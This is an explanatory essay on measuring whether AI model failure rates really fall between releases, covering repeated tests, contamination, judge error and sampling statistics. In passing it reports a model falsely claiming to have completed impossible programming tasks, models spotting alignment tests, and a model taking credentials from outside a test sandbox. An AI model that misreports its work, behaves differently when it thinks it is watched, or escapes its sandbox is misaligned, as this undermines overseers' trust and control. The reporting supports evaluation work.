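Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, access to a near-final version. In one test, Apollo gave the model an impossible programming task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model.

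This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 makes fewer factual errors. False statements about the world and false reports of the model's own work are different failure modes, and one can become rarer while the other becomes more common. Both "GPT-5.5 is more truthful" and "GPT-5.5 lies four times as often" would be bad summaries of these results. The model showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert action.

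The 29% also applies only when the task is impossible. If one in 1,000 real programming tasks were impossible and the model behaved as it did in the test, about 0.03% of all tasks would be impossible ones that it falsely reported completing. Its behaviour in real use could differ, because Apollo found signs that the model identified 22.1% of samples as possible alignment tests, compared with 17.3% for an earlier version of GPT-5.4.

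OpenAI has since reported progress on a similar failure. In its own test of misleading reports during programming, GPT-6 Astra's rate at the highest reasoning setting was a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But that test used different tasks, chosen to provoke dishonesty, so comparing its results with Apollo's 29% doesn't show how far the failure has declined since GPT-5.5.

### What only the vendor can measure

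Outsiders can test a model with their own prompts, but only the vendor knows what its users ask. For the GPT-5.4 Thinking release, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last response in each, and labelled the results automatically. An outside group would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to do this. Rejecting all vendor figures would therefore discard the best available evidence about ordinary use.

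Vendors also publish results that make them look bad. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 and o4-mini models hallucinated more than the older o1 on a test of questions about people. It also published Apollo's 29% in its system card. OpenAI estimated that fabricated facts had become more common in GPT-5.5's responses to representative ChatGPT prompts, though it suspects that removing personal details from the conversations may have caused false alarms in that category. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had disclosed worse results for GPT-5.3 Instant than for its predecessor on self-harm and disallowed sexual content.

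These disclosures make it less likely that OpenAI invents good results, but they don't rule out subtler bias, such as checking bad results more carefully than good ones. For example, when GPT-5.5's score on the hate benchmark dropped, OpenAI investigated and found that the grader had wrongly counted requests to translate offensive text. OpenAI was right to investigate, but a grader's mistakes can raise scores as well as lower them, so surprisingly good results deserve the same scrutiny.

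A corrected figure is not evidence of dishonesty. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to report what changed when they revise a figure. OpenAI did this in the change log of the GPT-6 Astra system card, where it attributed a revision of the HealthBench scores to a misconfigured test.

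### Grading a vendor's claim

The grades in the table depend on what the vendor has published to support each claim, so a true claim can still get a low grade.

| Grade | What the vendor has published | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Only a direction, such as "fewer hallucinations" | Anthropic's claim about Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the form VentureBeat reported it |
| Weak | A percentage fall and a rough description of the prompts, but no absolute rates | GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant |
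| Moderate | Absolute rates for a named old model and the new one, but not enough detail to judge the uncertainty or the choice of prompts | The launch figures for GPT-6 Astra |
| Good | Absolute rates with intervals, from the same prompts, settings and judge, plus how the vendor chose the prompts and how much useful work each model did | The GPT-5 production figures meet part of this standard |
| Strong | All of the above for a random sample of recent use, checked by an outsider with access to the data, such as an assessor embedded in the company | None of the claims in this table |

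A claim should drop a grade if the vendor chose the prompts because the old model failed on them, reported only the best of several settings, or combined decreases from different tests into one figure. It should rise a grade if an independent test of the same failure mode, using prompts the vendor didn't choose, shows a decrease of similar size.

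## Repeating the same test on successive models

Anyone who can use a model can repeat an earlier test on it without the vendor's help. If only the model has changed, a difference too large to be chance must come from the model. Keeping everything else the same is hard for long, because companies retire models, prompts become well known, and tests become too easy.

### Fifty published findings, repeated

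Queen and Zou repeated tests of this kind for 50 widely cited findings about language models, including the finding that models invent citations. Queen and Zou ran each experiment on 20 large and small models, which eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. According to Gubailovsky's Russian article *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More* (2026), the findings first appeared between late 2022 and late 2025.

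They put every result on one scale, the relative effect size *e*, where 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it has disappeared. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to *e* against the models' release dates and read off its value for 30 September 2026. They called the finding expired if that value was 0.2 or less.

| Verdict | Findings | Share | What they include |
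|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations, abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Failing questions that take two steps, inventing names of software packages, giving in to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly matters of preference and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Favouring one's own answers as a judge, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

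Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings had weakened or no longer held, but some lasted much longer than others. Gubailovsky reports that models stopped reasoning at length about simple arithmetic within six weeks of the paper that described this behavior, while a tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

Two of the results concern sycophancy. Newer models are much less likely to drop a correct answer because a user objects, but their praise depends more than before on what the user seems to like. A company could cite the first result to show that sycophancy is becoming rarer, and a critic could cite the second to show the opposite, but they would be talking about different failure modes.

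The finding about judges matters here because many tests use one model to grade another. If models increasingly favour their own answers, a developer's newest model may seem to improve partly because a related model is grading it. Using a fixed answer key reduces this risk. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compared answers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models with reference answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then rechecked the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly right. This suggests that few of those failures were unfair, but the recheck didn't cover wrong answers that Gemini had passed.

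### How far invented citations have fallen

In the original experiment on citations, Walters and Wilder covered 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had invented 18% in the same study. Queen and Zou (2026) found that some recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invent citations, though some others still do. In a commentary on Queen and Zou, Stephen Turner describes the rate of invented citations for the best current models as at or approaching zero.

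This is strong evidence of improvement on that task, but the size of the improvement depends on which model is the starting point. In 2023, GPT-4's effect was already a third the size of GPT-3.5's (18 / 55 = 0.33), so much of the fall since "2023" is a difference between two models tested in the same paper. Someone paying for GPT-4 at the time would have seen a much smaller change than someone using the free version.

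A finding can also be labeled "expired" while the failure is still common. If *e* for citations is simply the new share of fakes divided by 55%, the finding expires once the share falls to 11%. At that rate, a list of ten references would still contain a fake more often than not. The recent models Queen and Zou tested do much better than this, but readers can't tell that from the label alone.

Naser asked ten models for references in four fields, from structural engineering to biomedicine, and searched for those references in three bibliographic databases. Based on these searches, the share classed as invented ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%. The models included two pairs of successive versions.

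| | References given | Found | Not found | Share not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 4,282 | 3,542 | 45.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 3,149 | 406 | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 3,964 | 3,781 | 48.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 2,949 | 3,885 | 56.8% |

OpenAI's newer small model produced 89% fewer unfindable references than its predecessor, but also 26% fewer real ones. Anthropic's newer small model, Haiku 4.5, produced more unfindable references and fewer real ones than Haiku 3.5. A web search confirmed that eight of a sample of 75 "unfindable" references do exist. If this error affects both Haiku versions equally, correcting it lowers both rates by about a tenth, and Haiku 4.5 still does worse than Haiku 3.5.

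This is consistent with Queen and Zou, who tested newer models and looked at the trend across a whole panel. But it means that a downward trend across models is a poor reason to assume that any particular upgrade will help.

### What the expiry rate can be used for

Queen and Zou's figure of 44% for faults that have nearly vanished applies to their 50 findings, not to the faults of AI systems in general. Their sample is far from random, and even a random sample of 50 known faults would give a 95% interval of about 31% to 58%.

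People cite striking findings widely, and developers are more likely to fix a fault that is widely mocked. Striking first results also tend to be overestimates. Suppose a model's true failure rate was 45%, but the first study happened to measure 55% and became well known for that result. An accurate repeat on the unchanged model would give an *e* of 0.82, which looks like a modest improvement. The remedy is to rerun the original model, if it still exists, as with prompts that a vendor chose because the old model failed on them.

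A list of findings published by late 2025 also leaves out faults that researchers noticed only later. Old faults can fade while new ones appear, and a study that starts from the old ones will mostly record the fading. Queen and Zou's sample makes sense for their question, how long published findings stay true, but less so as an index of AI reliability.

A finding can expire while the effect is still strong in some models. Suppose five new models have effects of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.7. The average is 0.18, below the threshold, but the fifth model's users face most of the original problem. The trend line can also be misleading if the mix of models in the panel changes over time. If later models were larger on average than earlier ones, the line would slope down for any fault that is less common in large models, even if neither small nor large models had improved. Plotting the two sizes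 separately would reveal this.

Finally, reusing the same prompts makes the comparison fair, but requests typed into a 2023 chatbot may poorly represent what people now ask of a system that searches the web and works for an hour on its own.

### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

Repeating an identical test can still give the wrong impression. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. The result that drew the most attention was GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime, which fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model less capable.

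Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answered "prime" would get full marks, and one that always answered "not prime" would get none. The table shows two imaginary models of this kind.

| | Accuracy on primes | Accuracy on non-primes | Accuracy on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "prime" 97.6% of the time | 97.6% | 2.4% | 50% |
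| Says "prime" 2.4% of the time | 2.4% | 97.6% | 50% |

Neither model can recognise a prime, yet the original test would show an almost total collapse from the first to the second.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added non-primes to the test. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version, or from well above chance to about chance. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when prompted to. This fits fairly well with Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, but it responded differently to certain prompts, and users needed slightly different ones to elicit its capabilities.

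Whatever its cause, the change was a real failure for a developer whose software relied on the old prompt. But GPT-4 now failing on that prompt didn't mean it could no longer recognise primes.

A test of a failure mode should therefore include cases that call for opposite responses. A citation test with only requests for nonexistent papers gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything, while one with only requests for real papers penalizes every answer of "I don't know". If the test includes both kinds of request and scores them separately, a change in the model's default between answering and refusing will raise one score and lower the other.

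It also helps to word the request in several ways. Naser asked for "recent and influential" works in some prompts and "seminal and foundational" ones in others. All ten models invented references more often when asked for recent works, by 19 percentage points overall. A tester who changed that one phrase between two releases could easily mistake the effect of the wording for an improvement or decline in the model.

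### Prompts that developers have seen

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the data that developers train models on, which is called contamination. A model may then answer the test correctly while still having the underlying fault. One well-known question that may be contaminated is how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". Language models once got this wrong regularly and now almost always get it right. That improvement alone doesn't show whether they learned to count letters or memorized the answer for that word.

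Asking about other words would show which. For citations, a tester could add new topics to the 42 that Walters and Wilder used. Suppose a recent model invents 1% of references on the old topics and 6% on the new ones. Compared with the original 55%, the rate is 98% lower on the old topics and 89% lower on the new ones. Both drops are large, but only the second is much evidence of how the model would do on topics nobody has tested before.

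The comparison assumes that the new topics are as hard as the old ones. The surest way to check this is to run both sets on an old model. If the old model does equally badly on both, a gap between the new model's scores on the two sets probably comes from contamination.

*Humanity's First Exam* includes a check for contamination. Its researchers wrote original questions, then made variants of each by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, while keeping the required skill the same. They published 112 of the final 544 prompts and kept 432 private. If later models improve on the public prompts but not on the private ones, that is good reason to suspect contamination. A private set isn't perfectly safe, because testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

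The researchers kept only prompts that had made at least one of seven models fail. Comparing those seven with later models would therefore favour the later ones, for the same reason that a vendor's collection of past failures does. But none of the seven are among the 18 models in the published results, so comparisons among the 18 largely avoid the problem.

### Tests that have become too easy

If a model makes no mistakes on a test, its successor can't score higher. This is called saturation, and it's a particular problem for claims about rare failures.

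If a model invents none of 200 references, its true rate could still be about 1.5%. If a later model halves a rate of 1% to 0.5%, a test would need about 4,700 references from each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Walters and Wilder's 636 references were plenty to distinguish 55% from 18%, but would now be far too few to detect that halving.

One answer is to concentrate on questions that the model gets right only some of the time. NinjaHawk (2026) did this in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* to investigate the frequent complaint that companies quietly make their models worse after launch. The pseudonymous developer put 2,336 questions to Claude Opus 5.5 four times each. On about 97% of them, the model was right every time or wrong every time, so NinjaHawk kept a panel of 78 questions and asked those every day.

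Accuracy on the panel was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. NinjaHawk estimated the last change at −1.5 points with a standard error of 1.8, which gives a 95% interval from a fall of about five points to a rise of two. The test would probably have detected a large deterioration, but not a small one. It was still far more sensitive than the full set of questions. A five-point drop on 78 of 2,336 questions would have lowered the overall score by less than 0.2 points if the other answers stayed the same.

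However, this selection misses many of the rare failures. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time has a 66% chance of passing all four tries, in which case it is left out of the panel. A panel of questions that the model gets right about half the time is good at detecting general drift, but measuring whether a one-in-ten or one-in-a-hundred fault has become rarer requires many repetitions of questions that the model usually gets right.

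### One try per question

A test that asks each question once gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate if it has enough questions. But a model's answer to the same question can vary, so asking once can't show whether the model fails occasionally on all questions or often on a few. The difference matters a lot to people who make the same kind of request every day.

*Humanity's First Exam* measured this by running each prompt six times. From the number of correct answers, *c*, it calculates the chance that four runs picked at random from the six would all be correct:

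> chance that all four are correct = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from the correct ones. If all six runs are correct, the chance is 1. If five are correct, the chance is 5/15, or one third, although the ordinary accuracy is 83%. The score for a family of four related prompts is the product of their four chances, so a model gets full credit only if every run of every prompt is correct.

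The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. All five answered correctly at least once in every family, so most of their errors were lapses on tasks they could do. Across the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual tasks, such as counting objects in a picture.

If a model had an independent 97% chance of success on every try, it would get 16 out of 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual strict score is much higher because errors cluster in certain families. Users whose work falls into those families will see the same mistake repeatedly, and other users may never see one. A fall in the average error rate could come from eliminating a few bad clusters or from a small improvement everywhere, and a tester who asks each question only once can't tell which happened.

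### Answers that change from day to day

Running a prompt six times in one session still misses changes between sessions, such as an update to a company's search tool or a change in the news. If an old model is tested on one day in March and a new one on one day in October, part of any difference in their results may come from such changes rather than from the models.

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. One of the five criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question.

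Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures as current, or a rule from one part of the UK as UK-wide. In a handful of cases their answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. A single test could have recorded an inconsistent chatbot as reliable or unreliable, depending on the day.

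Daily repetition takes a lot of labour, which probably explains the small number of questions. A question that is hard one day is usually hard the next, so 70 answers to it are not 70 independent pieces of evidence about a chatbot's general accuracy. With 22 questions, Full Fact can show how much answers fluctuate and on which kinds of question, but it can't estimate how often chatbots mislead the British public.

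The correct answers to questions about current affairs can also change between tests. If a benefit rate goes up in April, a tester using last year's answer key will mark the new rate wrong, and a chatbot with up-to-date information may seem to fail more often. The tester has to update the key and keep a dated copy of each version.

### Models that nobody can run any more

The best way to resolve most doubts about a repeated test is to run the old model again, but that's often impossible. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in the study were no longer available by 17 August 2026.

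*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,242 biomedical papers that used language models. For 42% of them, the model's developer had already retired it when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out afterwards. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for retirement on 23 October 2026, ten days before Queen and Zou published. Researchers can probably no longer test those models on new citation prompts.

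A provider may also send requests for an old model to a newer one. *Humanity's First Exam* left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of its final tests because Google had by then withdrawn the model and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Someone who hadn't noticed would have tested Gemini 3.6 Flash under both names and concluded that nothing had changed.

Testers can take three precautions, but they have to start before the old model disappears. They can run the old and new models side by side while both are available. They can save every raw answer as well as the scores, so that a better judge can regrade the answers later. They can also include an open model and keep its files. If that model's score changes between years under the same settings, the test has changed, perhaps through a new judge or a bigger bibliographic database, and similar changes in the other models' scores may have the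 same cause. Wolfrath and colleagues likewise recommend archiving open models for work that others may need to repeat, and recording the exact version of any commercial model.

Saved answers cover only the questions asked at the time. A tester who suspects contamination in 2026 and writes new variants of the test questions has no 2023 answers to those variants for comparison.

### Models that suspect a test

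A language model may behave differently when its prompt looks like an evaluation. Test prompts are often tidier or more dramatic than real ones, and models learn from a lot of text about how researchers test AI. If newer models recognise tests more often, a failure can become rarer in tests without becoming rarer in use.

Whether a model suspects it is being tested matters most for misbehaviour it could avoid by being more careful. It is a less plausible explanation for a drop in invented citations, because suspecting a test doesn't tell a model which papers exist, although it might make the model more likely to say it doesn't know.

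*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a recent example. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

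How much of the fall could suspicion explain? Suppose Mythos 5.2 never left the sandbox when it suspected a test, and left it in a share *u* of the other scenarios. If it suspected a test in a share *s* of all scenarios, then:

> measured rate = (1 − *s*) × *u*

If *s* were a half, *u* would be 6.2%, still 84% below the 39% rate for Mythos 5. Suspicion alone could explain the whole fall only if the model suspected a test in 92% of scenarios and stayed inside the sandbox in all of them. How often the model voices suspicion can't rule this out, because a model can act on a suspicion without voicing it.

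A tester can compare failure rates between scenarios where the model said it suspected a test and those where it didn't. If the rates are similar, suspicion is less likely to be affecting the results, though the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also differ in other ways. A better approach is to make the test more realistic by using prompts from real conversations, as OpenAI did in its estimates for ordinary traffic. Such prompts give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do.

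Even without any suspicion, the 3.1% would not measure how often Mythos 5.2 oversteps its limits in real tasks. Like Apollo's 29% for impossible programming tasks, it applies only to the tested situation, which was a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened.

### Published rates are usually old

Many claims of decline compare a current model's failure rate with one from a published study, so the age of the study's model matters. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that compared language models. The newest identifiable model in each study had a median age of 474 days at publication, which is a conservative figure because any older models in the study were not counted. Among the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor.

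Slow peer review is only part of the reason. Among journal articles that appeared after the successor's release and had usable dates, 80.6% reached the journal when the successor was already out. Preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal, used models about 109 days younger than those in journal submissions, after adjustment for the year and how Gabashvili found the papers.

Turner's example is a study published in PLOS One in April 2026, in which doctoral students outperformed "generative AI" on several kinds of exam question. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson says a new system can overturn a result within a week of its publication.

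A failure rate in a study published a year ago typically comes from a model more than two years old. The study is therefore a poor guide to current models, but it can still provide the earlier figure in a comparison if the reader dates that figure by the model's version and the day of the test. Dating it by publication makes the decline look faster than it was. For example, if a rate halves between a model from early 2024 and one from late 2026, but the earlier study came out in mid-2025, the improvement will seem to have taken little more than a year.

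### From the test to ordinary use

A well-run repeated test establishes that one model fails less often than another on certain prompts, with certain tools and settings. This is a causal claim, and a stronger one than any complaint count can support. Queen and Zou have good evidence for such a claim about citations.

The failure rate in use also depends on things that the test holds fixed, such as how often people ask for sources. When Naser gave the ten models the same topics without asking for references, their 3,030 responses contained no formal citations, real or invented. A test that always asks for references therefore can't show how often a chatbot's users receive fake references.

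## Estimating the rate from samples of real use

A company that runs a chatbot can measure failures directly by checking a random sample of its production traffic (the real requests users send and the responses they get).

To measure a trend, an analyst first defines the unit to be counted and what qualifies as a failure, then samples responses at random from each of two periods, so that every response in a period has the same chance of selection. The analyst removes dates and model names, shuffles the two samples together and has people label each response. After the labelling is finished, the analyst separates the responses by period and calculates the rates. Labellers who know which responses came from the new model may judge them more leniently, and other cues can also influence them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended products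 and films exist in a catalogue, used a labelling form that displayed an automatic verdict, which tends to pull people's labels towards it.

Each period should cover several weeks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the median variation between weeks under one model was larger than the median change from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation. Either way, comparing one week in spring with one week in autumn is risky.

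Labellers also need enough context to recognise a failure. *MonitrLLM* (2026) examines 194 real conversations and finds that most failures are apparent only to someone who also reads the user's note on the outcome. To recognise an invented reference, a labeller needs a good bibliographic index.

Suppose people label 5,000 responses from each period and find 100 failures in the first and 60 in the second. The rates are 2.0% (95% interval 1.6% to 2.4%) and 1.2% (0.9% to 1.5%). The interval for the difference is:

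> (*p₁* − *p₂*) ± 1.96 × √[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂*]

The estimated fall is 0.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 1.3), or 40% in relative terms (interval 18% to 56%). The rate almost certainly fell, but the samples are too small to confirm or refute a claim that it halved.

With smaller samples, even a large fall in the failure rate can be hard to distinguish from chance. The 194 conversations in *MonitrLLM* included 45 failures, or 23%, with a confidence interval of about 18% to 30%. A second sample of the same size would need to have 29 failures or fewer, a drop of more than a third, for the difference to be statistically significant.

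### Failures that software records by itself

Software records every instance of some failures, so measuring their rate requires no sampling or labelling. *RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that runs language models at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The paper reports about 80 days of data from one service on one cluster of servers. Daily requests grew while the failure rate declined, and later in the period the rate was below 0.01% on nearly every day. Connection problems, such as an unreachable server, caused 40.9% of the failures, execution errors and missed deadlines 34.6%, and shortages of memory or capacity 19.4%.

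A complete log has no sampling error, which matters at such low rates. At 0.01%, a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain one failure on average. The log also records when each failure happened. Guo and colleagues report that some fixes sharply reduced errors on the day they went live, which is good evidence that those fixes worked. The long decline is slightly harder to interpret, because some updates also changed the diagnostic logging and could have changed what counted as an error.

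However, a request that promptly returns an invented reference counts as a success in such a log. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) contrasts a coin toss, whose outcome anyone can see, with a language-model service, where a person or another model has to judge the outcome from recorded evidence and may be biased.

A log of technical failures can therefore look clean even when the system works badly. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, its automatic quality gate flagged no failures, while people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The chatbot's known faults included adding items to the basket that nobody had ordered. The gate failed a conversation only if the software crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.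 A company relying on this gate would have seen a failure rate of zero before and after any improvement. A language model that also rated the conversations noted possible bugs in 125 of 220 conversations in a larger set, but the gate did not use its notes.

### How many responses it takes

If a random sample of *n* responses contains no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. It comes from finding the rate *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

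> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to samples of 100,000 conversations. In a sample of that size, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

The rule prevents the common mistake of treating zero observed failures as proof of improvement. Suppose a team finds three failures in 1,000 responses before an update and none in 1,000 afterwards. The new rate could still be 0.3%, the same rate the team measured before. The rule also covers only failures that the labels catch. If the gate flags none of 100 conversations with the coffee chatbot, it probably flags at most about 3% of conversations overall, but the chatbot's failure rate could be higher if the gate misses failures.

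To detect a fall from *p₁* to *p₂*, the number of responses needed in each period is roughly:

> *n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. It assumes that the analyst tests only once, at the end, because testing repeatedly as data come in requires stricter rules.

| Starting rate | Responses per period to detect a halving | Responses per period to detect a fall of a fifth |
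|---|---|---|
| 10% | 430 | 3,200 |
| 1% | 4,700 | 35,000 |
| 0.1% | 47,000 | 350,000 |
| 0.01% | 470,000 | 3,500,000 |

When failures are rare, the precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the samples contain. Detecting that the rate has halved requires about 47 failures in the first sample and 24 in the second, whether finding them takes 5,000 responses or half a million.

These numbers hold only if responses fail independently, but a user who gets one invented reference often asks the kind of question that produces more. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) warns that correlated responses make ordinary intervals too narrow. The usual remedy is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of responses per user and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With five responses per user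 and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the required sample rises from 4,700 responses to about 8,500.

### Sampling more heavily where failures are likely

With stratified sampling, an analyst can label many fewer responses by sampling more heavily from the kinds of request that tend to produce the failure, then weighting the results to match real traffic. In the hypothetical example below, a chatbot's users rarely ask for sources, but most invented references occur when they do.

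| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Responses labelled | Failures | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for sources | 5% | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 0.90% |
| Everything else | 95% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.095% |

Adding the last column gives an overall rate of about 1.0%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 7,750 labels for the same precision, nearly four times the 2,000 used here. Without the weights, the 181 failures in those 2,000 responses would give a rate of 9%. Vendors' hard-case test sets overstate the rate in the same way, because they sample difficult requests without weighting the results to match real use.

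If the program sorts requests imperfectly, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased, as long as the analyst samples at random from both groups and weights each group by the share of requests the program put in it. Neglecting the large, safe-looking group is a greater danger. Even if the 1,000 responses sampled from that group had contained no failures, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which would add almost 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate.

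For the rarest failures, Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample towards misbehaviour, then correcting for the skew. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests a related approach on computer code. With the same number of labels as that approach, direct sampling found no examples of most of the failures in the study.

### When the judge makes mistakes

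Few companies will pay people to label 47,000 responses, so they often use a judge, a model or program that labels outputs as failures or not. Its accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of good responses that it leaves unflagged. The rate it reports is:

> flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

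Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its inventors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

> true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When failures are rare, specificity matters most, because even a small error rate on the many good responses produces a lot of false alarms. If the true failure rate is 1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.89% of responses, and more than half of those are fine. The table shows what happens in the second period if only the chatbot or only the judge improves.

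| | True rate | Specificity | Flagged rate | Fall in flagged rate | Corrected with the first period's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 1% | 99% | 1.89% | | 1% |
| Chatbot improves | 0.5% | 99% | 1.445% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Judge improves | 1% | 99.5% | 1.395% | 26% | 0.44% |

A real halving of the failure rate appears as a fall of only 24% in the uncorrected rate. A slightly better judge lowers the uncorrected rate by 26% even when the chatbot hasn't improved. The correction recovers the true rate if the judge is stable, but if the judge has changed, using its old specificity turns the false 26% fall into a false 56% fall.

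Judge errors also increase the sample needed. Even if the analyst knows this judge's accuracy exactly, detecting the halving takes about 13,000 judged responses per period instead of 4,700.

A judge that agrees well with people may still be useless for measuring rare failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares a judge with one researcher's blind labels on 200 responses and reports 80% agreement. The published figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of about 84%. Those rates are reasonable for finding failures on prompts that often produce them, which was the study's purpose. But if this judge were used on a chatbot whose failure rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, the share of responses flagged would fall only from 16.9% to 16.6%.

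The simplest protection is to use the same version of the judge, with the same instructions, on responses from both periods. If that version is no longer available, the analyst can re-label the saved responses from the first period with the new one. But even an unchanged judge can become less accurate as the responses change, for instance if the AI starts inventing coauthors, which the judge misses, instead of titles. So people also need to label some responses from each period.

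Those human labels have to include plenty of good responses, because a judge can raise false alarms only on good responses. A collection of known failures measures only sensitivity. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity estimate for one set of films was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses 94 labels to estimate specificity for a different task, and sets any negative result to zero. When a judge flags nothing, as the coffee chatbot's gate did, no correction can recover the true rate.

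### Combining the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels every response, and people label a random subset of the same responses. The difference between the judge's rate and the human rate on that subset shows how far off the judge is on average, so the analyst subtracts it from the judge's overall rate. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

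> estimated rate = human rate on the subset + *λ* × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the subset)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate based only on the human labels. Suppose the judge flags 1.89% of a million responses. In a subset of 1,000, it flags 21 (2.1%) and people find 11 failures (1.1%). The subset evidently has a slightly higher share of suspicious responses than the traffic as a whole. With *λ* at 0.5, the estimate is 1.1% + 0.5 × (1.89% − 2.1%), or about 1.0%.

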